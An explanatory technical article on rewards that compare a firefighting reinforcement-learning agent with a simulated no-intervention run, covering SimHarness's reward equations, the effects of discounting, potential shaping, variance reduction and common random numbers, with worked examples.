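# Rewards measured against a simulated no-intervention run: how they are built and how they fail

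## What does it mean to score an agent against a run in which it does nothing?

A baseline-relative reward scores a learning agent by how much better things go when it acts than when it does nothing. The designer simulates the same situation twice, once with the agent acting and once with it idle, and rewards the agent for the difference between the two results. These rewards suit problems in which damage spreads unless someone intervenes, such as wildfires, house fires or power grid failures.

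In an invented example, a spark starts a fire in one cell of a 10,000-cell forest map, and a steady wind blows from the west. In one simulation nobody fights the fire, and 2,000 cells burn before it dies out. In the other, a firefighting agent clears strips of ground ahead of the flames, and 1,200 cells burn. The agent has saved 800 cells, or 40% of the area that would have burned without it.

The *loss* is the damage the designer wants to reduce, which in this example is the number of burned cells. The *no-intervention run* is the simulation in which the agent is idle. It serves here as the *baseline*, the general term for whatever the designer compares the agent's result with. Its total loss is the *baseline loss*, L0, and the loss when the agent acts is L1. The *saving* is L0 − L1, or 2,000 − 1,200 = 800. The *normalised saving* is (L0 − L1)/L0, or 800/2,000 = 0.4.

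### The agent and its simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error inside an *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state* (in a wildfire simulation, which cells are burning, how the wind blows and where the agent stands). The agent uses a rule, its *policy*, to pick an *action*, such as moving north or clearing a cell. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. One run from the starting state to the end is an *episode*.

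Training looks for a policy with a high expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps gets 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84. For a firefighter, clearing a strip that the fire will reach twenty steps later is worth about 82% of its eventual reward at γ = 0.99 but about 1% at γ = 0.8, so at 0.8 spraying the nearest flame will usually look better.

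Doing nothing is a policy that picks the empty action in every state. Murphy describes *regret* as the difference between the expected reward of an agent's policy and that of a reference policy. The saving is the same type of comparison, with doing nothing as the reference policy.

The *simulator* is the program that works out the next state. *JaxWildfire* (Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) describes a wildfire simulator in which every cell is unburned, burning or burned out. An unburned cell catches fire during a step with probability 1 − e^(−sλ), where λ is the expected number of sparks from burning neighbours (higher downwind and uphill) and s is how easily the cell's vegetation ignites. The program draws a random number to determine whether the cell catches fire. A *random seed* is the number that starts the generator of these draws, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.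 A *scenario* is one starting situation together with its random events. For a wildfire, this means a particular ignition point, terrain, weather and sequence of draws.

The random events belong in that definition because luck can easily outweigh the agent's contribution. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator that can save a fire at any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay it with and without one agent's suppression. Suppression in this simulator cannot make a fire burn more, but when the two replays used independent random draws, 46.9% of the measured effects were negative, and the variance was 934 times what it was with shared draws. With shared draws, no measured effect was negative. So L0 and L1 have to come from the same scenario, with the same random events, for their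 difference to mean much for a single fire.

### Difference, ratio and share

Designers combine L0 and L1 in three common ways. Suppose the same agent faces a mild fire and a severe one. If the agent did nothing, the mild fire would burn 200 cells and the severe one would burn 5,000.

| | Mild fire | Severe fire |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss, L0 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Loss with the agent, L1 | 80 | 4,000 |
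| Difference, L0 − L1 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Ratio, L1/L0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Normalised difference, (L0 − L1)/L0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The ratio and the normalised difference carry the same information, because (L0 − L1)/L0 = 1 − L1/L0. An agent that changes nothing gets a ratio of 1 and a normalised saving of 0, while an agent that prevents all the loss gets a ratio of 0 and a saving of 1. If the agent increases the loss, the saving is negative and can fall far below zero. For example, an agent that turned the mild fire into one of 1,000 cells would score −4.

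So the choice is between an amount and a share. Within a single scenario the choice hardly matters, because L0 is the same for every policy and all three formulas rank the policies in the same order. Across scenarios the two can disagree. The agent did far better on the severe fire when measured by the difference, but three times as well on the mild one when measured by the share.

Actual fire seasons show the same disagreement. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that assigns elite US firefighting crews to simultaneous fires, and compares its plans with a simulated season in which no crews go out. With crews staying in their own regions, the plans saved an estimated 148,185 acres in summer 2023, or 4.31% of the area burned in the no-crew simulation, and 183,924 acres in summer 2024, or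 2.07%. Dividing the acres by the percentages gives no-crew losses of roughly 3.4 million and 8.9 million acres. The optimiser saved more land in the second year but a smaller share of it, probably because the season was worse and the number of crews stayed the same.

The number of acres saved is more useful for deciding whether more crews are worth their cost, while the share saved is more useful for comparing two planners that faced different seasons. If both planners faced the same season, either figure gives the same comparison. In 2023, the optimiser saved about 2.07 times as much as the best simple rule that Boussioux and colleagues tried, whether measured in acres or percentage points.

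### Why compare with doing nothing at all?

A designer could just penalize the agent for damage, as Çakır and colleagues do. They trained a simulated air tanker on a 20-by-20 map with a penalty at every step proportional to the number of burning cells, plus a reward of 10 for putting the fire out completely. The tanker learned to extinguish the fire even though this reward has no baseline, so a firefighting agent doesn't need one to learn.

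Raw loss mixes the agent's skill with the severity of the scenario. In the invented example, the agent loses 80 cells in one fire and 4,000 in the other, and most of that fifty-fold gap comes from the fires. An observer who saw only the losses could not tell a good agent in a severe fire from a poor agent in a mild one. This may matter little on a small map with a fixed wind, but it becomes a problem when the scenarios range from a smouldering field to a firestorm.

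The share also has the advantage that people can read it. Zu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FireGround*, test language models that steer firefighting robots through burning 3D homes, and report a "Saved Value Ratio". They add up the remaining durability of the objects in the home before ignition (V_init), at the end of the robots' run (V_agent), and at the end of a matched run without robots (V_free). The score is

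(V_agent − V_free) / (V_init − V_free).

This formula is the normalised saving in other symbols. The baseline loss L0 is V_init − V_free and the loss with the robots L1 is V_init − V_agent, so L0 − L1 = V_agent − V_free. The saving is given as a percentage of L0, so readers can interpret it without knowing how much furniture was in the house. In a task where a single robot had to find the fires with its own camera, human operators saved 25.74% of the value that the fire would otherwise have destroyed, and the best language model given the same images saved 15.69%.

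Dividing by L0 corrects for how much was at stake in a scenario, but not for how much anybody could have saved. That amount can differ between a fire close to the robot's starting point and one that has already spread to three rooms. In the simplest task, with one robot and full information about the scene, GLM-5.3-Flash saved 0.73% in one scenario and 54.13% in another.

A normalised saving also measures only what the designer chose to count. Zu and colleagues apply the same formula separately to the health of civilians in the house. In their hardest symbolic-input task, the models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra had similar scores for property (40.98% and 39.97%) and health (48.31% and 51.35%). But Terra's robots got 86.11% of the civilians out alive and Luna's only 52.78%, a gap that readers wouldn't expect from either score.

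### Reward, evaluation score and penalty

The same comparison with an idle run can do quite different jobs, and it helps to keep them apart.

When the comparison is used as a *training reward*, the learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour in whatever direction raises the reward. Tapley, Dotter and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Wildfire Mitigation in Simulated Disaster Environments*, train a firefighting agent on a normalised saving. Moghaddasi uses a narrower version, the *difference reward*, which is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have had without one agent's action. Each of eight agents is rewarded for the burning that its own suppression prevented in that step. This amount is divided by the size of the map, which is the same for every fire, so the reward is a scaled difference and not a share of L0. The difference reward lowered a measure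 of burning over the whole map to 20.9%, from 26.6% when all eight agents received the same team reward, and it did better in all eight pairs of training runs. This is decent evidence that a comparison with inaction can help agents learn, at least when several of them share credit for the result.

When the comparison is used as an *evaluation score*, it is made after the agent has acted and doesn't change the agent. The Saved Value Ratio and the acre counts for the crew optimiser are both scores of this kind. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), a power-grid competition design, makes a looser comparison, reporting results for trained agents beside those of a "Do Nothing" agent. The best trained agent did much better than the idle one. Doing nothing is often a good policy on a power grid, though, and the trained agent's designers let its learned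 part act only when the grid was in a critical state, because needless actions could do damage.

A flaw in a training reward is worse than a flaw in an evaluation score, which misleads the people who read it. The learning algorithm will train the agent to exploit the flaw in the reward if that increases its reward. Evaluation scores have a somewhat similar effect when developers repeatedly use them to choose agents, because agents that benefit from the flaw are more likely to be chosen.

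The comparison can also be used as a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) belongs to a line of work on impact penalties, which deduct reward when the agent makes the world differ from a baseline. A firefighting reward gives the agent credit for improvements over the idle run, whereas a crude impact penalty would count even a rescued forest as a side effect, because the forest would have burned without the agent. The paper warns that a poor choice of baseline can itself create bad incentives.

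### Two questions to ask of any baseline

A *fixed baseline* is one the agent can't change, while an *influenced baseline* depends on the agent's own earlier behaviour. The reference runs of Zu and colleagues are fixed, because they take place without robots and are the same for every model. Moghaddasi's difference reward has an influenced baseline, because each replay starts from the fire as the agents' previous actions have left it. An influenced baseline isn't necessarily harmful, but it creates a way to raise the score that a fixed baseline rules out. In the first fire, where L0 = 2,000 and L1 = 1,200, an agent that could raise L0 to 3,000 without changing L1 would increase its normalised saving from 0.4 to 0.6 without saving any more trees.

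*Is the baseline simulated correctly?* If the first fire would have burned 1,500 cells unopposed but the simulated L0 is 2,000, an agent that stands still gets credit for saving 25%. A similar error can occur even when the whole experiment runs in one simulator. For each scenario, Zu and colleagues ran the fire seven times without robots and used the run with the greatest loss as the reference. If the seven runs differ, a robot that never moved should score slightly above zero on average.

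The problem is harder with real fires, because nobody can observe how a fire would have grown without the crews that fought it. Boussioux and colleagues learned their model of fire growth from 8,336 daily records of US wildfires, after removing days on which a fire grew by more than about 4,000 acres. Agencies had sent more crews to the more dangerous fires, which makes crews look less useful than they are, and the researchers applied a statistical correction for the part of this bias that was observable in their data. They acknowledge that the absolute savings depend on the fire model. Their ranking of one plan against another is probably less sensitive to the model, since every plan in a season is compared with the same L0, but it still depends on the model because the same equations predict both the fire without crews and what each crew achieves.

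## How is such a reward built?

SimFire and SimHarness are open-source programs from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. SimFire simulates wildfires, and SimHarness trains agents to fight them. They are a good early example because Tapley and colleagues, who presented them in 2023, published the code, the main training settings and every equation of the reward. The reward is the normalised saving, (L0 − L1)/L0, but the agent receives it in small instalments while the fire burns, which causes most of the complications.

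### The fire, the agent and the idle run

The experiment uses a map of 128 × 128 cells (16,384 in total). It represents land near Coalinga, California, close to the site of the 2020 Mineral Fire, with 2019 vegetation and terrain. SimFire calculates the fire's rate of spread using the Rothermel equations, a standard model from 1972 that accounts for fuel, moisture, wind and slope. The fire starts at a random place in each episode.

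A single agent plays the firefighter. It always starts halfway down the left edge of the map and moves up, down, left or right. It can also turn cells into *fireline*, which is ground scraped down to mineral soil so nothing is left to burn. The agent gets four actions for each update of the fire.

The agent learns with a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to find out what happens. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% during training, which lasted 14,000 episodes and 8,273,288 steps, an average of about 591 steps per episode.

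For each episode, SimHarness also simulates the same fire with no firelines. Tapley and colleagues call this no-intervention run the benchmark simulation. It is a fixed baseline and has to finish before the agent's first action, because both the reward and the agent's input use its final result.

This reward requires a second simulation for every random ignition. The extra computation is manageable on a small map, but not trivial. Çakır and colleagues, who discuss SimHarness among other tools, say slow simulators limit the complexity of the tasks researchers can train agents for.

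### From damaged cells to a reward

At each step t, SimHarness counts the damaged cells in both runs:

D₁(t) = burned cells + burning cells + fireline cells (with the agent)

D₀(t) = burned cells + burning cells (without the agent)

Fireline counts as damage because a stripped cell has lost its vegetation, just as a burned one has. Otherwise, an agent could strip the forest ahead of the fire and get full credit for saving it.

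The next two equations give the new damage since the previous step:

ΔD₁(t) = D₁(t) − D₁(t − 1)

ΔD₀(t) = D₀(t) − D₀(t − 1)

The total number of endangered cells is the number that have burned by the end of the no-intervention run. This is the baseline loss, L0. The reward for the step is then

r(t) = (ΔD₀(t) − ΔD₁(t)) / L0.

The reward is positive when the unopposed fire is destroying cells faster than the fire and the agent together are in the agent's run, and negative when it is destroying them more slowly.

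Suppose 4,000 cells would burn without the agent. With the agent, 1,300 burn and 200 become fireline. This invented episode lasts 600 steps, about as long as the average training episode, and the table divides it into four periods of 150 steps. The agent digs its line during the first two periods, and the fire reaches the line in the third.

| Steps | New damage without the agent | New damage with the agent | Reward |
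|---|---|---|---|
| 1–150 | 300 | 300 burned + 100 fireline | −0.025 |
| 151–300 | 700 | 600 burned + 100 fireline | 0 |
| 301–450 | 1,600 | 300 burned | +0.325 |
| 451–600 | 1,400 | 100 burned | +0.325 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,300 burned + 200 fireline | 0.625 |

The rewards add up to 0.625, which is the share of the endangered area that the agent saved: (4,000 − 1,500)/4,000. This is no accident of the numbers. When the rewards are added, each intermediate count appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first and last counts:

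r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) = (D₀(T) − D₀(0) − D₁(T) + D₁(0)) / L0

This is a *telescoping sum*. Both runs start with the same burning cells, so D₀(0) and D₁(0) cancel too. At the end, D₀(T) is L0 and D₁(T) is L1, which leaves (L0 − L1)/L0.

The designer could have given the whole 0.625 at the end of the episode. Splitting it into smaller rewards along the way gives the same total but provides the learning algorithm with much earlier feedback, which matters when an episode has about 600 steps.

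The cancellation depends on counting both runs to the end. A fire that meets firelines can go out long before the unopposed one does, and Tapley and colleagues track the number of steps saved in this way. Suppose the agent contains the fire after losing 100 cells, when the unopposed fire has burned 150. If the episode stops there, the rewards add up to 50/4,000, or 0.0125, although the agent has saved 97.5% of the endangered area. The agent would then have a reason to keep a small fire burning to keep earning rewards. An implementation can avoid this by adding all the remaining no-intervention damage to the last reward. The paper's equations don't show whether SimHarness does so.

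### What a fireline earns

Apart from discounting, each cell's contribution to the return depends only on what happens to that cell in the two runs. The table below gives this contribution in units of one endangered cell, so +1 means 1/4,000 in the example. The last column includes a bonus that Tapley and colleagues add each time the agent digs fireline on an unburned cell that has none yet.

| Without the agent, the cell | With the agent, the cell | Reward | Reward with bonus |
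|---|---|---|---|
| burns | stays intact | +1 | +1 |
| burns | burns | 0 | 0 |
| burns | becomes fireline | 0 | +0.06 |
| stays intact | becomes fireline | −1 | −0.94 |
| stays intact | burns | −1 | −1 |

So digging on a cell that would have burned anyway carries no penalty, but digging on a cell that the fire would never have reached is penalized as much as letting a cell burn. A good line runs through land that the unopposed fire would burn, and its reward comes from the cells it protects behind it.

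Each fireline cell adds a bonus of 0.25 divided by the number of cells on the map, or about 0.000015. In the example, a damaged cell lowers the return by 1/4,000, or 0.00025, about sixteen times as much. L0 can't be larger than the map, so the bonus can never offset more than a quarter of the penalty for a wasted cell. The 200 fireline cells together add 0.003, which raises the return from 0.625 to 0.628.

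The stated purpose of the bonus is to get the agent to dig more, so that it sees more examples of how fire reacts to a line. The incentive is rather weak. Early in training the agent acts at random, and in the example only 24% of the map is doomed to burn. A fireline cell dug at a random spot that protects nothing else therefore loses 0.7 of a cell on average, even with the bonus. Random digging would break even only if 80% of the map were doomed. The agent still has to discover, mostly by luck, that some lines hold the fire back.

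A larger bonus would encourage more digging, but it would also be easier to exploit. OpenEnv's *Wildfire Containment Interface* (undated) describes a training environment partly inspired by SimFire and SimHarness, but it uses absolute rewards and no idle run. It gives a reward of 0.15 for each firebreak on unburned fuel and by default supplies material for 50 of them, so breaks can earn up to 7.5. The end-of-episode bonus for containing the fire and keeping cells unburned is at most 1. The agent also loses reward for cells that catch fire and burn, but it can collect the 7.5 with breaks that stop nothing. In SimHarness, covering the entire map with fireline would earn a bonus of only 0.25 and incur a far larger penalty for the stripped land.

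Some evidence also suggests that rewarding activity works less well than rewarding results. In one arm of Moghaddasi's wildfire experiment, each agent earned a reward for every cell it treated on or next to a burning cell, whether or not the treatment prevented anything. These agents did consistently worse than agents trained on the difference reward.

### What the discount does to the sum

The telescoping sum counts every reward at full value, but SimHarness trains its agent with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 50 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its value. The return therefore no longer corresponds exactly to the area saved, because it depends on when each loss occurs as well as on the final count.

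One result is that the agent is rewarded for delaying the fire, even if it saves no cells in the end. Suppose 100 cells burn at a certain step in the no-intervention run, but the agent keeps them from burning for another 50 steps. The agent gains 100/4,000 = 0.025 when the cells burn in the no-intervention run. It loses 0.025 when they burn in its own run 50 steps later, but discounted back to the earlier step, that loss is only 0.015. The agent keeps about 0.01, as much as it would get for saving 40 of those cells permanently. The designer intends this reward to reflect the final area saved, which the delay doesn't increase, though 50 extra steps might well help a real crew, since reinforcements could arrive or the wind could drop.

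Discounting also discourages digging early. The agent is penalized for a fireline cell as soon as it digs the cell, but gets the offsetting credit only when the unopposed fire would have reached it. If the agent digs 50 steps before then, the penalty is 1 and the discounted credit is 0.61, a net loss of 0.39 of a cell. In the example, the bonus of 0.06 makes up for the discount only if the agent digs at most six steps ahead, which is one or two fire updates at four actions per update.

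The reward for saving the cells behind the line also arrives late. In the four-period example, if each period's reward arrives at the middle of the period and is discounted once for every action, the plan that saves 62.5% of the endangered area has a discounted return of about −0.003 from the first step, or −0.002 with the bonus. An agent that does nothing gets 0, so the discounted return ranks doing nothing slightly above a plan that saves 2,500 cells. This happens because the penalty for the line comes early and almost all the benefit comes after step 300, when a reward counts for less than 5% of its value. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same plan would have a return of 0.39.

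An agent in training can instead dig later and closer to the flames, where the penalty and the credit are only a few steps apart, and the published examples suggest that the SimHarness agent did learn to dig lines that saved a lot of land. Still, the discount probably pushed it towards short-term defence. Saving 300 cells that would burn in 50 steps would be worth 182 cells after discounting, while saving 900 that would burn in 250 steps would be worth only 73. Since every episode ends, a designer could avoid the problem by setting γ to 1, or reduce it by setting γ close enough to 1 that the discount stays mild over a whole fire. The usual drawback is that long-range returns are noisier and harder to learn.

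Shortening the comparison wouldn't help with firelines dug early. Under Moghaddasi's one-step difference reward, the agent gets no reward for digging a line far ahead of the fire, because the line prevents no burning in that step. When the fire reaches the line, the replay removes only the agent's action at that later step, so the line is in both versions and again adds no reward. Comparing with a whole run in which the agent does nothing at least credits the line eventually.

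### The idle run as an input

SimHarness uses the no-intervention run for more than the reward. At each step the agent's neural network receives three maps:

- the current fire, with the firelines and the agent's position
- the fire as it would look at the same moment without any firelines
- the fire as it would look at the end without any firelines.

The third map is useful to the agent because it marks the cells predicted to burn, which shows where the agent can dig without penalty and which land is worth protecting. In this experiment it may also be the agent's best clue to the direction of the fire. SimHarness can supply layers for fuel, elevation and wind, but the settings for this run list only the three fire maps as input. The agent therefore has to infer the effects of wind and slopes from the predicted fire, or rely on what its network has learned about this one piece of land.

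The second map also gives the agent information about ΔD₀, the growth of the unopposed fire, which the reward depends on. If the agent saw only its own fire, two situations that looked identical to it could bring different rewards. A DQN learns by predicting returns, so its predictions would be worse without this information.

The drawback is that a policy trained with these maps as input can't work without them. To use it on a real fire, someone would need the ignition point, fuel maps and a wind forecast, and would have to simulate the unopposed fire to its end before the agent could take its first action. The resulting forecast could be wrong, and the agent hasn't been trained to handle that, because the final map in training always predicts the simulated fire perfectly.

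A designer can use the comparison in the reward without including it in the agent's input. Moghaddasi's agents receive a 21 × 21 window of the map around them, a coarse summary of the whole fire, and their own type and equipment. The replays are used only to calculate rewards during training, so the trained agents can act without them. The SimHarness agent has an easier problem to learn, but it still needs the simulator after training.

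### What the experiment found

Tapley and colleagues plot four averages over the 14,000 episodes: the reward per episode, the area saved, the number of steps by which firelines shorten the fire, and the reduction in the burn rate. They also compare the final fire maps with and without the trained agent for three ignition points. In all three, they write, the agent "successfully saved a large section of land from being burned". In one, the fire starts almost level with the agent, which cuts straight across the map and keeps the fire out of the top half. They don't report the share of land saved in the text or tables.

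The formulas for the plotted measures also need some care. The paper defines the area saved as

burned cells with the agent + fireline cells − burned cells without the agent.

In the running example this gives 1,300 + 200 − 4,000 = −2,500, so the number falls as the agent does better. The caption describes the same measure as the number of cells left unburned and free of fireline at the end, which would be 14,884 on this map. The figure that fits the measure's name is 2,500. The formulas for steps saved and burn-rate reduction are reversed in the same way. These look like mistakes in the write-up, since the reward equation has the correct sign, but anyone who reimplements the measures from the paper will need to swap the terms.

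The burn rate has a separate problem. It is the number of lost cells divided by the length of the episode, so a fire that ends quickly can have a high rate even if it does little damage. For example, an agent that loses 1,500 cells in 100 steps has a burn rate of 15 cells per step. If the unopposed fire burns 4,000 cells in 400 steps, its rate is only 10, even though it burns 2,500 more cells.

A more serious fault came to light later. Every version of SimFire before 2.0.0 calculates the spread of fire incorrectly, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of simfire*. *SimFire Fire Simulator*, the software's page on the Python package index PyPI, gives the same reason for withdrawing an older version. Version 2.0.0 came out in 2024, after the paper, so the published agent must have trained on the faulty model. A mid-2024 record at Ecosyste.ms shows that SimHarness still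 required version 1.5.5, from September 2023. The fault doesn't affect the arithmetic of the reward, because both runs share the same fire model, but it makes it harder to say how well the agent's lines would work against a real fire.

Work on SimFire seems to have stopped. Its latest release, 2.0.1, dates from July 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded no changes to the code in the year to May 2026. MITRE still promotes the project in *ART3MIS and FiReLine* (undated), which presents the technology as a decision-support tool for fire services and lists a smaller burned area among its benefits, without giving figures.

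The experiment also leaves out several comparisons that would help in judging the reward. All the training took place on one piece of land, so the random ignitions test whether the agent can handle a new starting point but not new terrain, which could matter a good deal. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained coordinators for a simulated fleet of firefighting aircraft and found that one trained on an easier scenario did no better than random tactics in a harder one. The coordinator trained on the harder scenario kept most of its advantage in the easier one.

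Tapley and colleagues compare their agent only with no firefighting. They explain that a direct comparison with other tools was difficult because those tools didn't use real terrain data or a realistic fire model. But that doesn't rule out comparing the agent with a simple rule inside SimFire, such as digging a line a fixed distance downwind of the flames.

They also don't try a different reward. SimHarness lets users write their own reward functions, so the same agent could have trained on the same fires with a plain penalty for each newly damaged cell, or with the saving measured in cells instead of as a share. Without such a test, we can't tell how much the idle run contributed to what the agent learned. Moghaddasi's comparison of rewards doesn't answer this, because none of those rewards subtracts a whole run in which nobody fights the fire.

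## Does subtracting the baseline change what the agent learns?

Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy easier or harder to find, because it may remove noise from the reward or add more. In a team, subtracting a separate baseline for each agent can also show what that agent contributed.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose that scenarios come up at random and that L0 is a fixed number for each scenario. Write L1(π) for the loss when the agent follows policy π. The expected saving is then

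E[L0 − L1(π)] = E[L0] − E[L1(π)].

E[L0] is the average loss in the no-intervention runs, and this average is the same for every policy. So the policy with the highest expected saving also has the lowest expected loss. The rest of the ranking and the gaps between policies also stay the same. The table below compares two invented policies on a mild and a severe fire that are equally likely.

| | Mild fire | Severe fire | Average |
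|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss, L0 | 200 | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| Loss under policy A | 80 | 4,000 | 2,040 |
| Loss under policy B | 150 | 3,500 | 1,825 |
| Saving under policy A | 120 | 1,000 | 560 |
| Saving under policy B | 50 | 1,500 | 775 |

Policy B is better by 215 cells whether the designer compares losses or savings.

The proof holds only if the agent cannot influence L0 or which scenarios come up. An agent that could influence L0 could raise its reward by making the idle run worse. An agent with policy A that could choose its fires would pick the mild one if rewarded for low loss (80 cells against 4,000) but the severe one if rewarded for savings (1,000 against 120).

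The designer also has to consider the average. If the training software capped every saving at 500 cells, policy A would average 310 and policy B 275, reversing their ranking.

Finally, every episode has to count the whole idle run. Otherwise the amount subtracted depends on how soon the agent contains the fire.

The result still holds with discounting, because the discounted damage of the idle run is the same number for every policy. The short-sightedness of the SimHarness reward therefore comes from discounting the loss, not from the baseline. With a plain penalty for each newly damaged cell and the same discount factor, doing nothing would also score slightly higher than the plan that saves 62.5% of the endangered area.

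The result is a special case of the *potential shaping* theorem, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later extended it. The designer assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. This doesn't change which policies are optimal, provided Φ is zero whenever an episode ends. The idle run's part of the reward has this form if Φ is minus the discounted damage that the idle fire has yet to do. This Φ is zero at the end of an episode only if the idle fire has also burned out by then, which is the same condition as counting the whole idle run.

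Skalse and colleagues also list multiplying the reward by a positive constant as a harmless change. Dividing every reward by the size of the map is therefore safe, but dividing by L0 multiplies the reward by a different number in each scenario.

### What a value function already does

If the best policy is the same with and without the baseline, any benefit has to come from faster or more reliable learning. Many algorithms learn by *policy gradient*. The agent takes an action, observes the return G that follows, and makes the action more likely if the return was good or less likely if it was bad. To decide what counts as good, the algorithm subtracts a reference value b and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

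(G − b) ∇log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

On average, the choice of b has no effect on the update as long as b doesn't depend on the action. When we average over the actions, b multiplies

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so giving every action the same bonus can't make them all more likely. A good baseline b still matters in practice, because without it every action in a severe fire would receive a very low reward, and the algorithm would need a very large number of fires to detect the differences between actions.

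The usual choice for b is a *value function*, a learned prediction of the return from the current state. If the state shows the ignition point, the fuel and the wind, the value function can learn to predict that some fires will burn thousands of cells whatever the agent does. It then accounts for much of what L0 would, so adding L0 to the reward brings little extra benefit.

But a value function can't predict later luck, such as a change in the wind. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, show how much this can matter, using an agent that sends incoming jobs to one of two servers. The best policy is to choose the server with the shorter queue. A standard algorithm struggled to learn this simple rule, because the return is poor if a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good choice.

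Mao and colleagues then used a baseline b that took into account which jobs would arrive later. The training algorithm used this information, but the agent never saw it. The variance of the policy updates fell by a factor of 50, and the trained agent's test reward was 33% higher. The same method improved test rewards by between 25% and a factor of three on simulated robots facing random disturbances, such as a walker in gusty wind.

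They also prove that this kind of b doesn't bias learning, provided the agent's actions can't affect the random events. L0 satisfies this condition because it depends on the ignition, the weather and the random draws but not on the agent. So subtracting L0 doesn't bias learning, even though L0 contains information about the future.

An idle run is a rather crude choice for b, though. Mao and colleagues used the return that the agent could expect under the given events. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, did something similar for a network that plans short delivery routes. For each set of stops, they subtracted the length of the route found by the best version of the network so far. They reasoned that if a decent algorithm does badly on a problem, the problem is probably hard. This worked better than a learned value function or a running average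 of past results, and the extra runs increased computation by only about 25%. For a firefighting agent, a run with its best earlier policy would likewise give a better estimate than an idle run of how many cells a competent agent should lose.

The deep Q-network in SimHarness has no separate b, but its input includes a map of where the unopposed fire will end, so it could learn to allow for L0 even if the reward left it out. The idle run may have helped this agent more as an input than as a term in the reward, though Tapley and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

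### Common random numbers

How much noise the subtraction removes depends on how closely the two losses move together:

Var(L0 − L1) = Var(L0) + Var(L1) − 2Cov(L0, L1).

The variance measures how much a quantity varies around its average, and the standard deviation is its square root. The covariance is positive when fires with a high L0 also tend to have a high L1. Suppose L0 and L1 each have a standard deviation of 1,000 cells.

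- If the two runs are independent, the covariance is zero. The variance of the difference is 2,000,000, so its standard deviation is about 1,414.
- If the correlation is 0.99, the covariance is 990,000. The variance is 20,000 and the standard deviation about 141.

To estimate the average saving with a standard error of 10 cells, the designer would need about 20,000 pairs of independent runs but only 200 pairs of correlated ones.

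The standard deviation of L1 alone is 1,000, so subtracting an independent idle run makes the reward noisier than using no baseline. A matched idle run reduces the noise only if the covariance of L1 and L0 is more than half of Var(L0), which means a correlation above 0.5 when the two standard deviations are equal.

A skilled agent may well fail this test. Suppose it holds almost every fire to about 100 cells, with a standard deviation of 50, while L0 still has a standard deviation of 1,000. The saving then has a standard deviation of at least 950, and nearly all of its variation comes from the idle run. Unless a value function can filter out this variation, subtracting the baseline now makes learning noisier, although it helped when the agent was a beginner. The designer can avoid the problem by subtracting only a fraction β of L0. The best fraction is Cov(L0, L1)/Var(L0), which is at most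 0.05 here. This doesn't change the best policy, because βL0 is still a fixed number for each scenario.

Subtracting L0 also doesn't help to compare two agents that have fought the same fires, because L0 cancels out: (L0 − L1 for A) − (L0 − L1 for B) equals L1 for B − L1 for A. The comparison is more precise because both agents fought the same fires.

*Common random numbers* is the standard technique for correlating the results of two simulations. The designer gives both runs the same random events, so they differ only through the agent's actions. *DC-Ada* (2026), which uses the technique to tune teams of robots, points out that it reduces the chance of accepting a change that doesn't help or rejecting one that does.

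The benefit varies a lot. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes simulations of a treatment that prevents deaths from heavy bleeding after childbirth, with the treatment reaching either 10% or 90% of women. Common random numbers cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of 38 in one comparison and 3 in another. The correlation between the treated and untreated runs was weaker at 90% coverage, especially for deaths, which the treatment affects directly. Similarly, the more a firefighting agent changes the fire, the less its run should resemble the idle one.

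Sharing random events between the two runs doesn't always reduce variance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of an economic simulation, found that it helps when the outcomes are positively correlated and makes no difference when they are uncorrelated. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, includes a counterexample to the general claim that shared randomness reduces variance. In a fire, the correlation could be negative if the same gust pushes the unopposed fire into a lake and the partly contained fire into a forest. Sharing random events would then make the difference between the runs noisier.

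Using the same random seed doesn't always give two runs the same events. Many simulators take all their random draws from a single stream, and *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains how an intervention can change which draws each event gets. If a vaccine prevents one infection, the draws that would have been used for that person's illness go to other events, and everything that follows gets different numbers from those in the run without the vaccine. A fireline can do the same by saving a single cell. Calculating each random number from a label for the event, such as "cell 501, step 40", prevents this because the event gets the same draw in both runs whatever happens elsewhere.

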